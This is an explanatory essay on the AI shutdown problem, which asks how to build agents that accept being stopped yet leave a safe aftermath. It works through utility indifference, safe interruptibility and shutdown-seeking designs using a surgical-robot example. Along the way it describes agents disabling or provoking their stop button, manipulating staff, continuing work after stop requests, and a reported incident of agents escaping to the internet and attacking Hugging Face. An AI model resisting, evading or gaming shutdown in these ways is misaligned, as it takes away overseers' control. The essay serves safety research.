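# Why a safely shutdownable agent must still care about the state it leaves behind

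## What it means to stop an agent, and how stopping can do harm

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing a step, carrying it out through software tools or machinery, observing the result and choosing again, often with little human approval. The people responsible for it need a way to stop it, because it may be pursuing the wrong goal, or the right goal badly. Researchers have mostly studied how to build an agent that will not resist being stopped. They have paid less attention to the state in which an unfinished task leaves the world after the agent complies.

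An agent that obeys an order to stop can do harm if it is partway through a task. Suppose a surgical robot is told to stop after it has opened a patient's abdomen and clamped an artery. If it freezes, the patient may be in more danger than before the operation began. A driverless car that stops at once on a motorway is left in a live lane with traffic coming up behind it. An agent moving a company's records from one database to another may stop with half of them in each, leaving neither database usable.

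Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, also uses the surgical comparison. A surgeon with doubts about an operation should decline it rather than stop partway, and Claude should likewise raise concerns before starting a task, because incomplete actions can do more harm than finishing or never starting. This advice is for an agent that might abandon a task of its own accord, but when somebody else stops the agent, it does not choose when that happens.

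In software, activity can also outlast the agent. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that when the shutdown signal comes, a second agent may be doing work that the first one handed over, a task may be waiting on a timer, and a program that the agent started may be running without it. Some programs begin a task when they stop receiving a regular signal, so if the agent sends that signal, stopping the agent starts the task unless somebody disables it first. Stopping the agent also does not reverse changes it has already made to another organisation's system.

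A *stop signal* is the command or button press used to tell an agent to stop operating. The *aftermath* is the state in which the agent leaves the world when it stops, and what follows from that state.

### The shutdown problem

Theorists usually describe an agent's goals with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Since an agent rarely knows what its actions will lead to, it uses *expected utility*, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. For example, an action with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 9. An expected utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent "cares" about something if its utility depends on it, whether or not the agent has feelings.

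Almost any utility function gives a capable agent some reason to avoid being switched off, because the agent can usually achieve more of its goal by running. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a design problem in which programmers have written two utility functions. The normal utility function, U_N, measures how well the agent does its task if nobody presses a shutdown button. The programmers want the button because they may have got U_N wrong. The shutdown utility function, U_S, measures how well the agent stops once somebody presses the button. The problem is to combine the two into a single function that makes the agent shut down when the button is pressed, gives it no incentive to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise has it maximise U_N. The paper also requires any agents that this one builds to obey shutdown commands.

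According to Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, the agent should shut down when the button is pressed, not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

The obvious way to combine the functions, applying U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, can give the agent a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose a robot scores 10 for delivering coffee and 4 for shutting down on request, and the chance of a request is one half. Its expected score is 7 if it leaves the button alone. If disabling the button lowers its score by 1, its expected score is 9 when it does so, and it therefore disables the button. Raising the score for shutdown to 16 creates the opposite incentive, because the robot's expected score is now 13 if it leaves the button alone and 16 if it can ensure that somebody presses it. Soares and colleagues prove both results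 in general form. They regard the second as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make its programmers press it. One remedy, *utility indifference*, adds a correcting term so that the agent's expected utility is the same whether or not it is stopped.

Thornley shows that the difficulty also affects agents that don't maximise expected utility. He considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. He places six conditions on the agent, all of which look modest. For example, its preferences must be transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), it must think at least one step ahead, and it must not care about the tampering itself. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press, and if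 it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause it.

How much the theorems show about real danger is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an agent that gives weight to human wishes would treat an emphatic request to stop as evidence that continuing is risky, so the theorems need substantial further assumptions before they support predictions of catastrophe. He also defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may vary between them, and drops the ban on an agent causing its own shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to disaster perhaps ought to encourage it. If Thorstad is right, there is less reason to expect agents to resist shutdown, but a willing agent can still do harm by stopping badly, for example by leaving a patient on the operating table.

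### Whether, when and how

An agent might care about whether it is stopped, when it is stopped, and how the stop goes, including the aftermath. The coffee robot cares about the first because its score depends on whether it is stopped, and it will give something up to change the odds.

An agent can come to care about when it is shut down almost as easily. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and may run for either a short or a long time, finding between zero and five facts in each case. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the running time is the same. If it can also compare every possible outcome with every other, and does so consistently, then it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one of the two runs, and so may have a motive to hasten or delay its own shutdown. The agent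 has these preferences because it is useful and compares all outcomes consistently, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

The people in charge do want the agent to care about how it stops. A surgical robot that obeys promptly but has no preference between leaving a wound open and leaving it closed is a bad surgical robot. The puzzle is how to build an agent that gives a good deal of weight to how it stops but none to whether or when it is stopped.

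An agent's concern for the state it leaves behind is hard to separate from a preference about when, or whether, it is shut down. Stopping a surgical robot in the middle of an operation leaves the patient in a worse state than stopping it before or after the operation. A robot that cares about that state therefore seems to have a reason to prefer that the shutdown signal come at some moments rather than others, and perhaps that it not come at all. A design that completely removes this preference may also remove the robot's concern for the patient.

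The standard models largely avoid this difficulty by leaving out what happens after shutdown. In Thornley's model, the agent shuts down as soon as the button is pressed, and the course of events ends there. For one of his theorems, he also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two courses of events if they yield the same utility at each step and the button is pressed at the same time in both. The agent would therefore be indifferent between two operations that had gone equally well up to the press, even if one left the patient stable and the other left the patient bleeding. This simplification is reasonable for studying why an agent might tamper with a button, but it means that a solution to Thornley's problem may not be a solution for the surgical robot.

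Soares and colleagues give the agent slightly more to do after the signal. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent then takes one final action, which can be good or bad. They use U_S to define what counts as a good final action, and assume the programmers already have it. In a footnote, they call this assumption unrealistic and say that defining safe shutdown behaviour is a difficult problem in its own right.

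Later work still uses the word "safely" without always explaining what it requires. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, ask for agents that people can safely turn off, whereas Thornley asks only for agents that shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) discusses a standard that explicitly separates the condition that the agent always shuts down on request from the condition that shutting it down is never harmful. The paper's own definition can meet the second condition if only states in which the agent shuts down harmlessly are counted as safe. This works logically, but someone still has to work out which states those are and how the agent can reach one.

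### Hard stops and wind-downs

A *hard stop* cuts the agent off immediately, and it takes no further action. A *wind-down* is a limited period after the stop signal in which the agent acts only to reach a *safe-stop state*, a condition in which people can leave the system without the agent and no serious harm results. This might mean that the car is stopped on the hard shoulder, or that the database is entirely in its old arrangement or entirely in its new one.

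Engineers faced the need for wind-downs long before AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, contrasts an escalator with a chemical plant. Anyone may press the red button on an escalator, and doing so is generally safe, although an abrupt halt can throw riders off their feet. For ordinary halts, some escalators slow to rest over a distance of up to a metre and a half. In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and a sudden loss of power may release them, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. Perez considers AI agents harder to stop safely than either, partly because a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, each of which somebody has to close out. In one scenario, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply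 most of a country's drinking water, and although halting it is plainly right, the taps stay dry for days afterwards.

The argument for hard stops is that the operator often presses the button because they suspect the agent is faulty, and a wind-down relies on that same agent to choose and carry out the last few steps. If the surgical robot has mistaken one artery for another, its attempt to make the patient safe will rest on the same mistake. If its goals are wrong, it may use the time for something other than stopping safely. Milder faults matter too. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that some language-model agents kept working after they had verified that a stop request was genuine, and cited unfinished work as the reason. Such an agent would be likely to treat a wind-down as extra time to finish its task.

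Sometimes agents must be stopped immediately, without time to wrap up their work, as an incident in July 2026 shows. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested found a way to communicate with one another and broke out to the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

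For this reason Perez holds that stopping an agent must depend on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls on developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, allow for this in a formal model that treats the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate events, so that a human command can take effect at once whatever the agent has decided. The model can also represent the opposite failure, in which an agent decides to obey but other agents it has set up carry on.

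An operator seldom has to commit to one kind of stop. A wind-down can have a time limit, followed by a hard stop. The Singapore Consensus recommends graded steps, from slowing and pausing an agent to isolating it and finally ending it. It makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary. A person or a second system may thus clean up when a suspect agent cannot be trusted to do so, provided that one is available and knows enough to take over.

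When stopping an agent, the operator often doesn't know which case this is, and the alarm may be false. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends procedures for resuming work safely if analysis later finds that an interruption was unwarranted. Those procedures are much easier to write when the work has stopped at a sensible point. The agent therefore has to be ready to wind down, but it may not get the chance. Much of what makes a hard stop tolerable has to happen before the signal, while the agent is still choosing how to do its task.

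### A surgical robot with two plans

Suppose a surgical robot can perform an operation in two ways. Its *fast plan* has no safe place to pause between the first incision and the final stitch. Its *staged plan* takes slightly longer because at several points the robot controls the bleeding and secures what it has done, so that the patient could safely wait for a human surgeon. The robot must choose a plan before it begins, knowing that a stop signal may come partway through.

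The fast plan is a little better if no signal comes, but the staged plan may be far better if one does, particularly if the stop is hard and the robot can do nothing more. The choice matters even with a wind-down, because on the staged plan the robot only has to reach the next resting point, while on the fast plan it may have none within reach.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, describes a more fanciful case with the same structure. An AI with orders to paint a car pink builds tiny self-copying machines to do the painting. If people switch off the AI, the machines keep working. But if the AI designed them all to destroy themselves on a single instruction, people can abandon the job at any point with little lasting effect. This precaution takes extra design work and is useful only if somebody calls off the job.

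A surgical robot that always picks the fast plan meets all three of Thornley's conditions. It halts as soon as the shutdown signal arrives, it has never tried to prevent or provoke the signal, and it operates quickly and well when nobody interrupts. But if the signal comes at the wrong moment, the robot leaves a patient open on the operating table.

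## Why exact indifference gives an agent no reason to prepare for a stop

Utility indifference, a well-known answer to the shutdown problem, removes an agent's motive to tamper with its stop button by making it plan as if nobody will ever press the button. Such an agent has no reason to give up anything to be easier to stop, so a surgical robot built this way would always pick the fast plan. Some learning agents have the same defect for much the same reason, and giving an agent the goal of shutting down does not fix it either.

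### The correcting term

Soares and colleagues adapt utility indifference from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors. Call the agent's first action, before any press, a1. Its overall utility, U, then has two parts:

- If nobody presses the button, U = U_N.
- If somebody presses it, U = U_S + f(a1).

The correcting term f(a1) depends on the first action:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

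Here E[U_N | no press; a1] is the normal utility the agent expects if it takes action a1 and nobody presses the button. E[U_S | press; a1] is the shutdown utility it expects if it takes a1 and somebody presses the button. The first part of the formula is a bonus that compensates the agent for the work it can no longer do, so the agent has no motive to prevent a press. The second part is a penalty equal to the shutdown utility it expects, so it has no motive to cause a press either.

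A fixed bonus would not keep an agent indifferent for long. If the agent won a lottery, it would have more to lose from a press, so it would have a reason to prevent one. The bonus therefore has to depend on what the agent does and, in a longer task, on everything it has done and seen so far.

With the correcting term in place, the agent's expected utility is easy to work out. If nobody presses the button, it is E[U_N | no press; a1]. If somebody does, it is E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1). Writing out f(a1) in full makes the two U_S terms cancel, which again leaves E[U_N | no press; a1]. So if the chance of a press is p:

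E[U; a1] = (1 − p) × E[U_N | no press; a1] + p × E[U_N | no press; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1]

Both p and U_S have dropped out, so the agent ranks its first actions only by how well its task would go if nobody pressed the button.

This does remove the incentive to disable the button for the coffee robot, which scored 10 for delivering coffee and 4 for shutting down, and lost 1 by disabling the button. If it leaves the button alone, the correcting term is 10 − 4 = 6, and its expected score is 10 whether or not a request comes. Disabling the button would lower its expected score to 9, so the robot leaves the button alone.

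### What the agent will not pay for

Soares and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that after a press, an agent with utility indifference chooses its final action exactly as an agent with the utility function U_S would. The correcting term depends only on the first action, which the agent has already taken, so it adds the same amount to the value of every final action and cannot change how they rank. If U_S rewards closing the wound, and the surgical robot has a wind-down in which to act, it will therefore close the wound as well as it can.

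The problem arises earlier, when the agent chooses its first action. Theorem 6 in the same paper compares two options. One is better for the task by a small amount ε if nobody presses the button. The other leads to a shutdown that is better by a large amount δ if somebody does. The agent prefers the first option however small ε is and however large δ is. This follows directly from the ranking above, in which U_S plays no part, and the correcting term shows how it happens. Choosing the first option lowers the agent's expected U_S by δ, but it also shrinks the penalty by δ, so the two changes cancel. The bonus rises by ε, so by its own calculation the agent gains even if somebody presses the button.

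Soares and colleagues describe an agent that runs a construction project and has to write the software for the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button. If this takes any extra time or computing power, the agent won't do it, even if U_S severely penalises machinery that fails to halt. Once somebody presses the button, the agent will try to stop the machines safely, but by then it may have no way to do so.

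The agent may treat the button itself the same way. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a cruder version of utility indifference and points out that an agent might find another use for the parts or computing power that its shutdown button takes up. The agent would then give up the button for even a slight benefit.

Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between two of their requirements. They want the agent to act just like a U_N maximiser until somebody presses the button, and to preserve its ability to shut down as it builds new systems. But a U_N maximiser would take the extra ε. They leave open how much time and effort an agent should spend on remaining easy to shut down. "At all costs" is not a good answer, because the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They say Armstrong's original version of the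 method avoids this particular failure but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, and so accept bad gambles.

### The two plans in numbers

Suppose the robot's fast plan is worth 100 if the robot finishes the operation and −1,000 if a stop signal interrupts it. The staged plan is worth 99 if the operation is finished and 0 if it is interrupted. U_N gives the values for a finished operation, and U_S gives those for an interrupted one. For simplicity, both use a single scale that reflects what matters to the patient.

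The correcting term is 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100 for the fast plan and 99 − 0 = 99 for the staged plan. If somebody presses the button, the robot's utility is −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 under the fast plan and 0 + 99 = 99 under the staged plan. These are the same utilities it gets without an interruption, so it prefers the fast plan by one point, however likely a stop is.

The chance of a stop matters a great deal to the patient. If it is 5%, the fast plan's expected value is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = 45, and the staged plan's is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 0 = 94.05.

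| Chance of a stop | Fast plan, value to patient | Staged plan, value to patient | Indifferent robot's own scores (fast, staged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 99.45 | 98.95 | 100, 99 |
| 1% | 89 | 98.01 | 100, 99 |
| 5% | 45 | 94.05 | 100, 99 |
| 50% | −450 | 49.5 | 100, 99 |

The staged plan loses one point if no signal comes and saves 1,000 if one does, so it is better for the patient whenever the chance of a stop is above 1 in 1,001, but the indifferent robot never switches to it.

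A robot with the same values but no correcting term would choose the staged plan at a 5% chance of a stop. It would also have a reason to interfere with the button, because disabling it at no cost and then using the fast plan would raise its expected utility from 94.05 to 100. The uncorrected robot has a reason both to prepare for a stop and to prevent one because it gives weight to the possibility of a stop. Utility indifference removes that weight and therefore both reasons.

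An indifferent robot may still choose the staged plan for some other reason. Suppose the hospital has power cuts, and a power cut halfway through the fast plan is as bad for the patient as a stop signal. Power cuts can happen when nobody presses the button, so they count towards U_N. If they are likely enough, the robot will choose the staged plan because of them, which will also make the patient safer if a stop signal comes. But the robot will reject any precaution that makes the expected outcome even slightly worse when nobody presses the button, however useful that precaution would be after a stop signal.

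*Human Control* proves that a utility-indifferent agent shuts down as it should, but only under several conditions. One is that the agent can still obey at the second step, whatever it did at the first. Another is that shutdown has non-negative expected utility for the human under every policy the agent could follow, or, in the paper's terms, that caution comes for free. With the figures above, the fast plan breaks this condition, so the theorem does not apply to any operating theatre where such a plan is available. The paper also notes that utility-indifferent agents do not prepare for a shutdown instruction, whereas causally indifferent agents do.

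One defence of indifference is that it can leave the agent with some reason to maintain its shutdown behaviour. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an indifference-based agent with an incentive to protect the reward function that makes it shut down, and suggests ways to strengthen that incentive. The paper finds that, under certain conditions, including some physical safeguards, the agent meets all six of the paper's requirements, one of which is that any successors it builds also shut down. This responds to the worry that an indifferent agent will lose its ability to obey. It does less to protect the patient, because a robot can keep its reward function intact and shut down promptly while still choosing the fast plan.

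Planning on the assumption that nobody presses the button can also lead an agent to arrange its own shutdown for when things go badly. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected utility given no press is 10, and it builds the arm. A surgical robot with the same flaw could gain by arranging to be stopped whenever an operation starts to go badly, which is when stopping would harm the patient most. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this problem. They consider the failure to preserve safe shutdown harder to fix, because the compensation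 that causes it is central to how utility indifference works.

### Learning agents that ignore interruptions

Many agents do not use a utility function written by a programmer. Reinforcement learning agents, for example, learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The idea of indifference also applies to them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Armstrong's result that making an agent indifferent to an event is equivalent, in a certain sense, to making it behave as if the event were certain not to happen.

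Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, try to give learning agents this kind of ignorance. They describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or, for a bigger reward, go outside and carry boxes in. It rains half the time, and when it does, somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. Because of these interruptions, the robot gets less out of working outside, and it may learn to stay in and sort boxes. Its owners would like it to learn the job as if nobody ever interrupted it. (In this story, the aftermath is the responsibility of the person who carries the robot in.)

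"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When a signal comes, an *interruption policy* chooses the agent's actions, for example by making a robot step back from a cliff edge or stop moving at once. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, even after many interruptions, it learns to behave as well as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again. At first the signal takes effect only some of the time, so that the agent can explore enough, and the probability that it takes effect then rises towards 1.

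Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate of the total future reward from taking each action in each situation. After every step, both methods adjust the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. They differ in how they value that next situation:

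- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available there, whatever the agent actually does next. Researchers call such a method *off-policy*.
- Sarsa uses the value of the action that the agent really takes next, even if an interruption forced it. This makes it *on-policy*.

Suppose the surgical robot trains on a simulator, where interruptions often freeze it just after the first incision of the fast plan, which loses it a lot of reward. With Q-learning, the robot learns that freezing there is a terrible action. But when it estimates the value of making the incision, it assumes it will take the best next action, which is to carry on operating, so the loss from freezing never lowers the fast plan's estimated value. With Sarsa, the loss does lower the incision's estimated value, and the robot can learn to prefer the staged plan.

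Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa isn't, and they repair Sarsa by making it ignore forced actions when it updates its estimates. This repair would remove the surgical robot's reason to choose the staged plan. They also show that even an idealised agent, too powerful for any real computer to run, can be safely interruptible in a weaker sense. They leave open whether every learning method can be.

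If a safely interruptible agent learns as though interruptions never happen, then a safe stop should depend on whoever designs the interruption. The paper's definition supports this, because it requires the agent to learn well under *any* interruption policy. In surgery, for example, the guarantee is the same whether the policy steadies the patient or drops the scalpel. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning together and also has a separate interruption policy take over.

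The definition also rules out preparation by the agent itself, as an example from one of Orseau and Armstrong's proofs shows. Their agent can stay where it is and collect 0.9 at every step, or move to a second position and collect 1 at every step. In the second position, however, an interruption forces it into an action worth nothing. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, an agent that allows for them does better by staying put. Orseau and Armstrong consider this a failure because the agent has let the interruptions change how it does its task. Their concern is understandable, since the agent that stays put avoids interruption altogether. The staged plan, by contrast, leaves the chance of a stop signal unchanged and only limits the damage. But a robot that gives up one point to use the staged plan also falls short of the best uninterrupted performance, so it fails the same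 test.

Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge this gap in the conclusion of their paper. If an agent knows about an interruption in advance, such as one at two o'clock every night, they want it to accept the interruption and to take steps so that the interruption harms its current work as little as possible. They say this "may require a completely different solution".

The agent's own choices matter even when the interruption is well designed. A good interruption policy is a wind-down that the designers have written in advance, which keeps a faulty agent from choosing the last few steps. But the wind-down has to start from wherever the agent is, and halfway through the fast plan there may be no sequence of actions that would make the patient safe.

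In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested agents in small simulated worlds made of square cells. In one test, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal, but the direct route passes through a cell where an interruption has a 50% chance of holding it until the end of the round. The agent can disable the interruptions by taking a longer route and stepping on a button. The on-policy agent A2C learned to do this. The off-policy agent Rainbow ignored the interruptions, after a small change to how it recorded actions that an interruption had overridden.

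Another test placed a flask of whisky on the agent's way to the goal. Drinking it earned 5 points but made the agent act at random about nine-tenths of the time afterwards, so it took much longer to reach the goal. Rainbow drank the whisky because its learning rule valued each position as if the agent would always make the best moves from there. When the researchers gave Rainbow Sarsa's learning rule instead, it learned to walk round the flask. These are very simple worlds, and drinking whisky is not the same as receiving a stop signal, but the learning rule that gave Rainbow no incentive to disable its off-switch also left it unable to plan for losing control of its own actions.

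### Agents whose goal is to shut down

Another approach gives up on indifference. Thorstad only permits an agent to encourage its own shutdown, but *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get useful work out of such an agent, people block it from shutting down until it has done what they want. For example, they might keep the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offer to open the safe in exchange for completed tasks. An agent that can't break the lock does the tasks, while one that has secretly become a skilled hacker breaks the lock and shuts itself down instead of using its skill to do harm.

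Goldstein and Robinson regard shutdown as a safe goal because an agent that has shut down no longer acts. They also think it is easy to define. For example, a designer could say that an agent has shut down when its use of computing power falls below some threshold. But this definition leaves out the state of the world around the agent. A surgical robot that cuts its use of computing power with a clamp still on the artery meets the definition as fully as one that has closed the wound. In one respect, a shutdown-seeking robot is worse than the utility-indifferent robot, which at least acts on a second set of values, U_S, once the signal has come. The shutdown-seeking robot has no such values and would have no reason to use a wind-down for the patient's benefit.

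The robot might even have a reason to leave things in a mess. Operators are most likely to press the button when something goes badly wrong, so the robot could get itself shut down by making something go wrong. Soares and colleagues saw this danger in rewarding shutdown too highly. When Goldstein and Robinson posted a draft online in 2023, one reader objected that failing catastrophically at difficult tasks would be far easier than succeeding. The reader added that an agent that wants to be shut down might do a great deal of harm, and not merely threaten it, since more harm would make shutdown more likely.

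In their draft, Goldstein and Robinson replied to the general worry about manipulation that it would not cause significant harm to people, because the agent would simply shut down and its designers could start again with another. This isn't convincing if the agent does the harm in order to be shut down. In the published version, they are more guarded. They treat manipulation as a sign that the designers have set up the agent's surroundings badly, and argue that the designers can learn from the failure and try again. For instance, the designers could punish misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", cutting the agent's computing power until it is almost off but can do nothing to hurry the process along. If obeying would get it switched off sooner, the agent should prefer to obey. To defeat the proposal, they say, a critic would have to show that no effective set-up is possible.

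A slow shutdown might deter an agent from causing trouble to get attention, but it doesn't reward the agent for leaving things in order. A surgical robot that gradually lost its ability to think during an operation would be a further danger to the patient.

The exchange of work for shutdown is more promising. A hospital could refuse to switch the robot off until the patient is stable, which would give the robot a reason to stabilize the patient. This works when the robot earns its shutdown by finishing the job, but not when an operator has to stop it early, because the robot then gets its reward however much of the job it has done. A footnote in the draft contains a possible repair, though it is proposed there for a different purpose. Designers could distinguish a "happy" shutdown, which the agent seeks, from a "sad" one, which it avoids, and reserve the happy kind for stops that leave the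 patient able to wait. But a robot that avoids sad shutdowns would have a motive to prevent a stop signal in the middle of the fast plan, so the designers would again have a robot that resists shutdown.

A shutdown-seeking agent might build other agents to help with its work, and these could still be running after it stops. Goldstein and Robinson argue that it would have the same worries about these agents going wrong as people have about AI, and so would probably give them the goal of shutting down too. A commenter on the draft known as Gwern replied that nothing in the agent's goal gives it a reason to care what a separate agent does. This objection seems right, and it applies to most of the aftermath. Once the agent has shut down, a patient's death cannot make the shutdown any less complete. Almost the only later event that could matter to the agent is somebody switching it back on. Another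 commenter feared that it might therefore disempower humanity before shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson answer a related worry, that an agent might disempower humanity in case its attempt to shut down failed. They point out that people might well block such a takeover, so a straightforward attempt at shutdown would be more reliable.

Training might also instil the wrong goal. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent trained to shut down could come to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake. It might then stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

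Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the proposal further and accepts that the goal of shutting down is not enough by itself. An agent with only that goal might blow up the world to ensure that it is switched off, or first release other powerful AI systems to check that it had succeeded. Conitzer therefore wants the agent to shut down "gracefully and quickly", without influencing the world much. To make this easy, he would run the agent inside two nested sandboxes, which limit what software can reach. The inner sandbox would be deliberately weak, with a simple, reliable shutdown button just outside it, while the outer one would be as strong as possible.

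Conitzer admits that grace and speed are hard to specify precisely, and suggests borrowing from research on agents that change their surroundings as little as possible, so that the agent presses the button and does nothing else. That would suit an agent that has just gained a dangerous ability and has nothing urgent to finish, but a surgical robot that did this mid-operation could seriously harm the patient. Stopping gracefully takes time in that case, so the robot would also need to know how much delay to accept.

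The same difficulty could arise on a much larger scale. Conitzer imagines a powerful system that finds a way to shut itself down only after years of work, when people have come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. They might be able to go back to an earlier, less capable system if the damage from the shutdown was not too immediate. But if a widely publicised discovery had enabled the shutdown, the earlier systems might now be able to shut themselves down too. He recommends obstacles that an agent will overcome either straight away or never, so that any shutdown happens before people rely on the system.

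## Designs that value a good stop without valuing the chance of one

Under utility indifference, the surgical robot plans as if it will never be stopped, so it has no reason to prevent a stop or prepare for one. Causal indifference and Neutrality+ make the robot consider the case where it is stopped, but give that case a weight that the robot's actions cannot change. The robot then has a reason to choose a plan that allows a good stop, but usually no reason to make a stop more or less likely. Neither design makes the robot care about the patient, so its designers still have to build that into its goals.

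### Causal indifference

A causally indifferent agent plans for two imagined cases. In one, something outside its control holds the button up, and in the other, something outside its control pushes the button down. It picks the plan with the highest total:

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

The word "do" means that the button's position is set regardless of what the agent has done. Learning that somebody has pressed the button, by contrast, might be evidence to the agent that the operation is going badly. *Human Control* credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, who wrote about it in 2016, and treats utility indifference as the version in which the agent imagines only the case where the button is not pressed.

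The fast plan is worth 100 if finished and −1,000 if interrupted, so its total is −900. The staged plan is worth 99 and 0, so its total is 99, and the robot chooses it. This simple sum counts both cases equally, as if a stop were as likely as not. Designers can instead give the stopped case a weight w and the other case 1 − w:

- Fast plan: 100(1 − w) − 1,000w = 100 − 1,100w
- Staged plan: 99(1 − w) + 0w = 99 − 99w

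The staged plan scores higher when w is above 1/1,001. It is also better for the patient when the real chance of a stop is above that same value, but the designers choose w and the robot cannot change it. The uncorrected robot could gain by disabling the button and using the fast plan. The causally indifferent robot gains nothing by doing this, because its calculation still includes a case where the button is pressed. If it has cut the wire between the button and its motors, it fails to stop in that case and U_S penalises it. For the same reason, it has an incentive not to build helpers that would refuse to shut down.

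All this depends on what U_S measures. When *Human Control* proves that causal indifference works, it uses a U_S that penalises only a failure to switch off, and separately assumes that switching the agent off does no harm. With that U_S, both surgical plans score 0 in the stopped case, and the robot goes back to the fast plan.

A fixed weight also ignores how likely a stop is. Suppose a third, very cautious plan is worth 60 if finished and 50 if interrupted. With equal weights, the robot prefers it to the staged plan, because 60 + 50 is more than 99. But if the chance of a stop is 1%, the cautious plan is worth only 59.9 to the patient, while the staged plan is worth 98.01. With w at 1 in 2,000, the robot makes the opposite mistake and picks the fast plan even if a surgeon is reaching for the button.

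Taylor's version of the design uses a hidden three-sided die:

- On one side, which comes up with a tiny probability ε, a hidden mechanism keeps the button from going down.
- On another, also with probability ε, the mechanism pushes the button down.
- On the remaining side, the mechanism does nothing, and the button goes down only if somebody pushes it.

The agent can see the button but not the die. Its utility comes from U_N if the mechanism holds the button up and from U_S if the mechanism pushes it down. If the mechanism does nothing, which is almost certain, the agent's utility is zero whatever happens. The agent therefore gains nothing by guarding the button or pressing it, because it can't change the button's position in the only cases it cares about. But it will gather resources and put off important decisions until it sees whether the button goes down, because it will then know which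 utility function applies.

One of Taylor's two objections is that the agent will accept bad bets, because it acts as if the button's position had nothing to do with whether people want to press it. Even when a surgeon is about to press the button, a robot with equal weights would take a bet in which it gains 11 points if the button stays up and loses 10 if the button goes down.

The other, more worrying objection is that when the mechanism holds the button up, people may try to press it, find that it doesn't move, and attack the agent some other way, such as with bombs, in Taylor's example. An attack would lower the agent's score on U_N, so the agent has a reason to prevent it, perhaps by psychologically manipulating people. In the operating theatre, staff who found the button jammed would probably try to pull the power cable, and the robot would have a reason to keep them away from it.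 Taylor thought that telling people not to attack the agent if the button fails was a brittle and unrealistic fix. She traced both problems to the agent's disregard for almost everything likely to happen, and was unsure whether any form of utility indifference could avoid them.

### POST and Neutrality+

Thornley's earlier theorem, that a useful agent nearly always cares about when it is shut down, assumed that the agent can compare every possible outcome with every other. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent without this ability.

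A *trajectory* is one possible life of the agent, made up of the situations it meets and the actions it takes. Two trajectories have the same length if the agent is shut down after the same number of steps in both. An agent satisfies POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) if it meets two conditions:

- It has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

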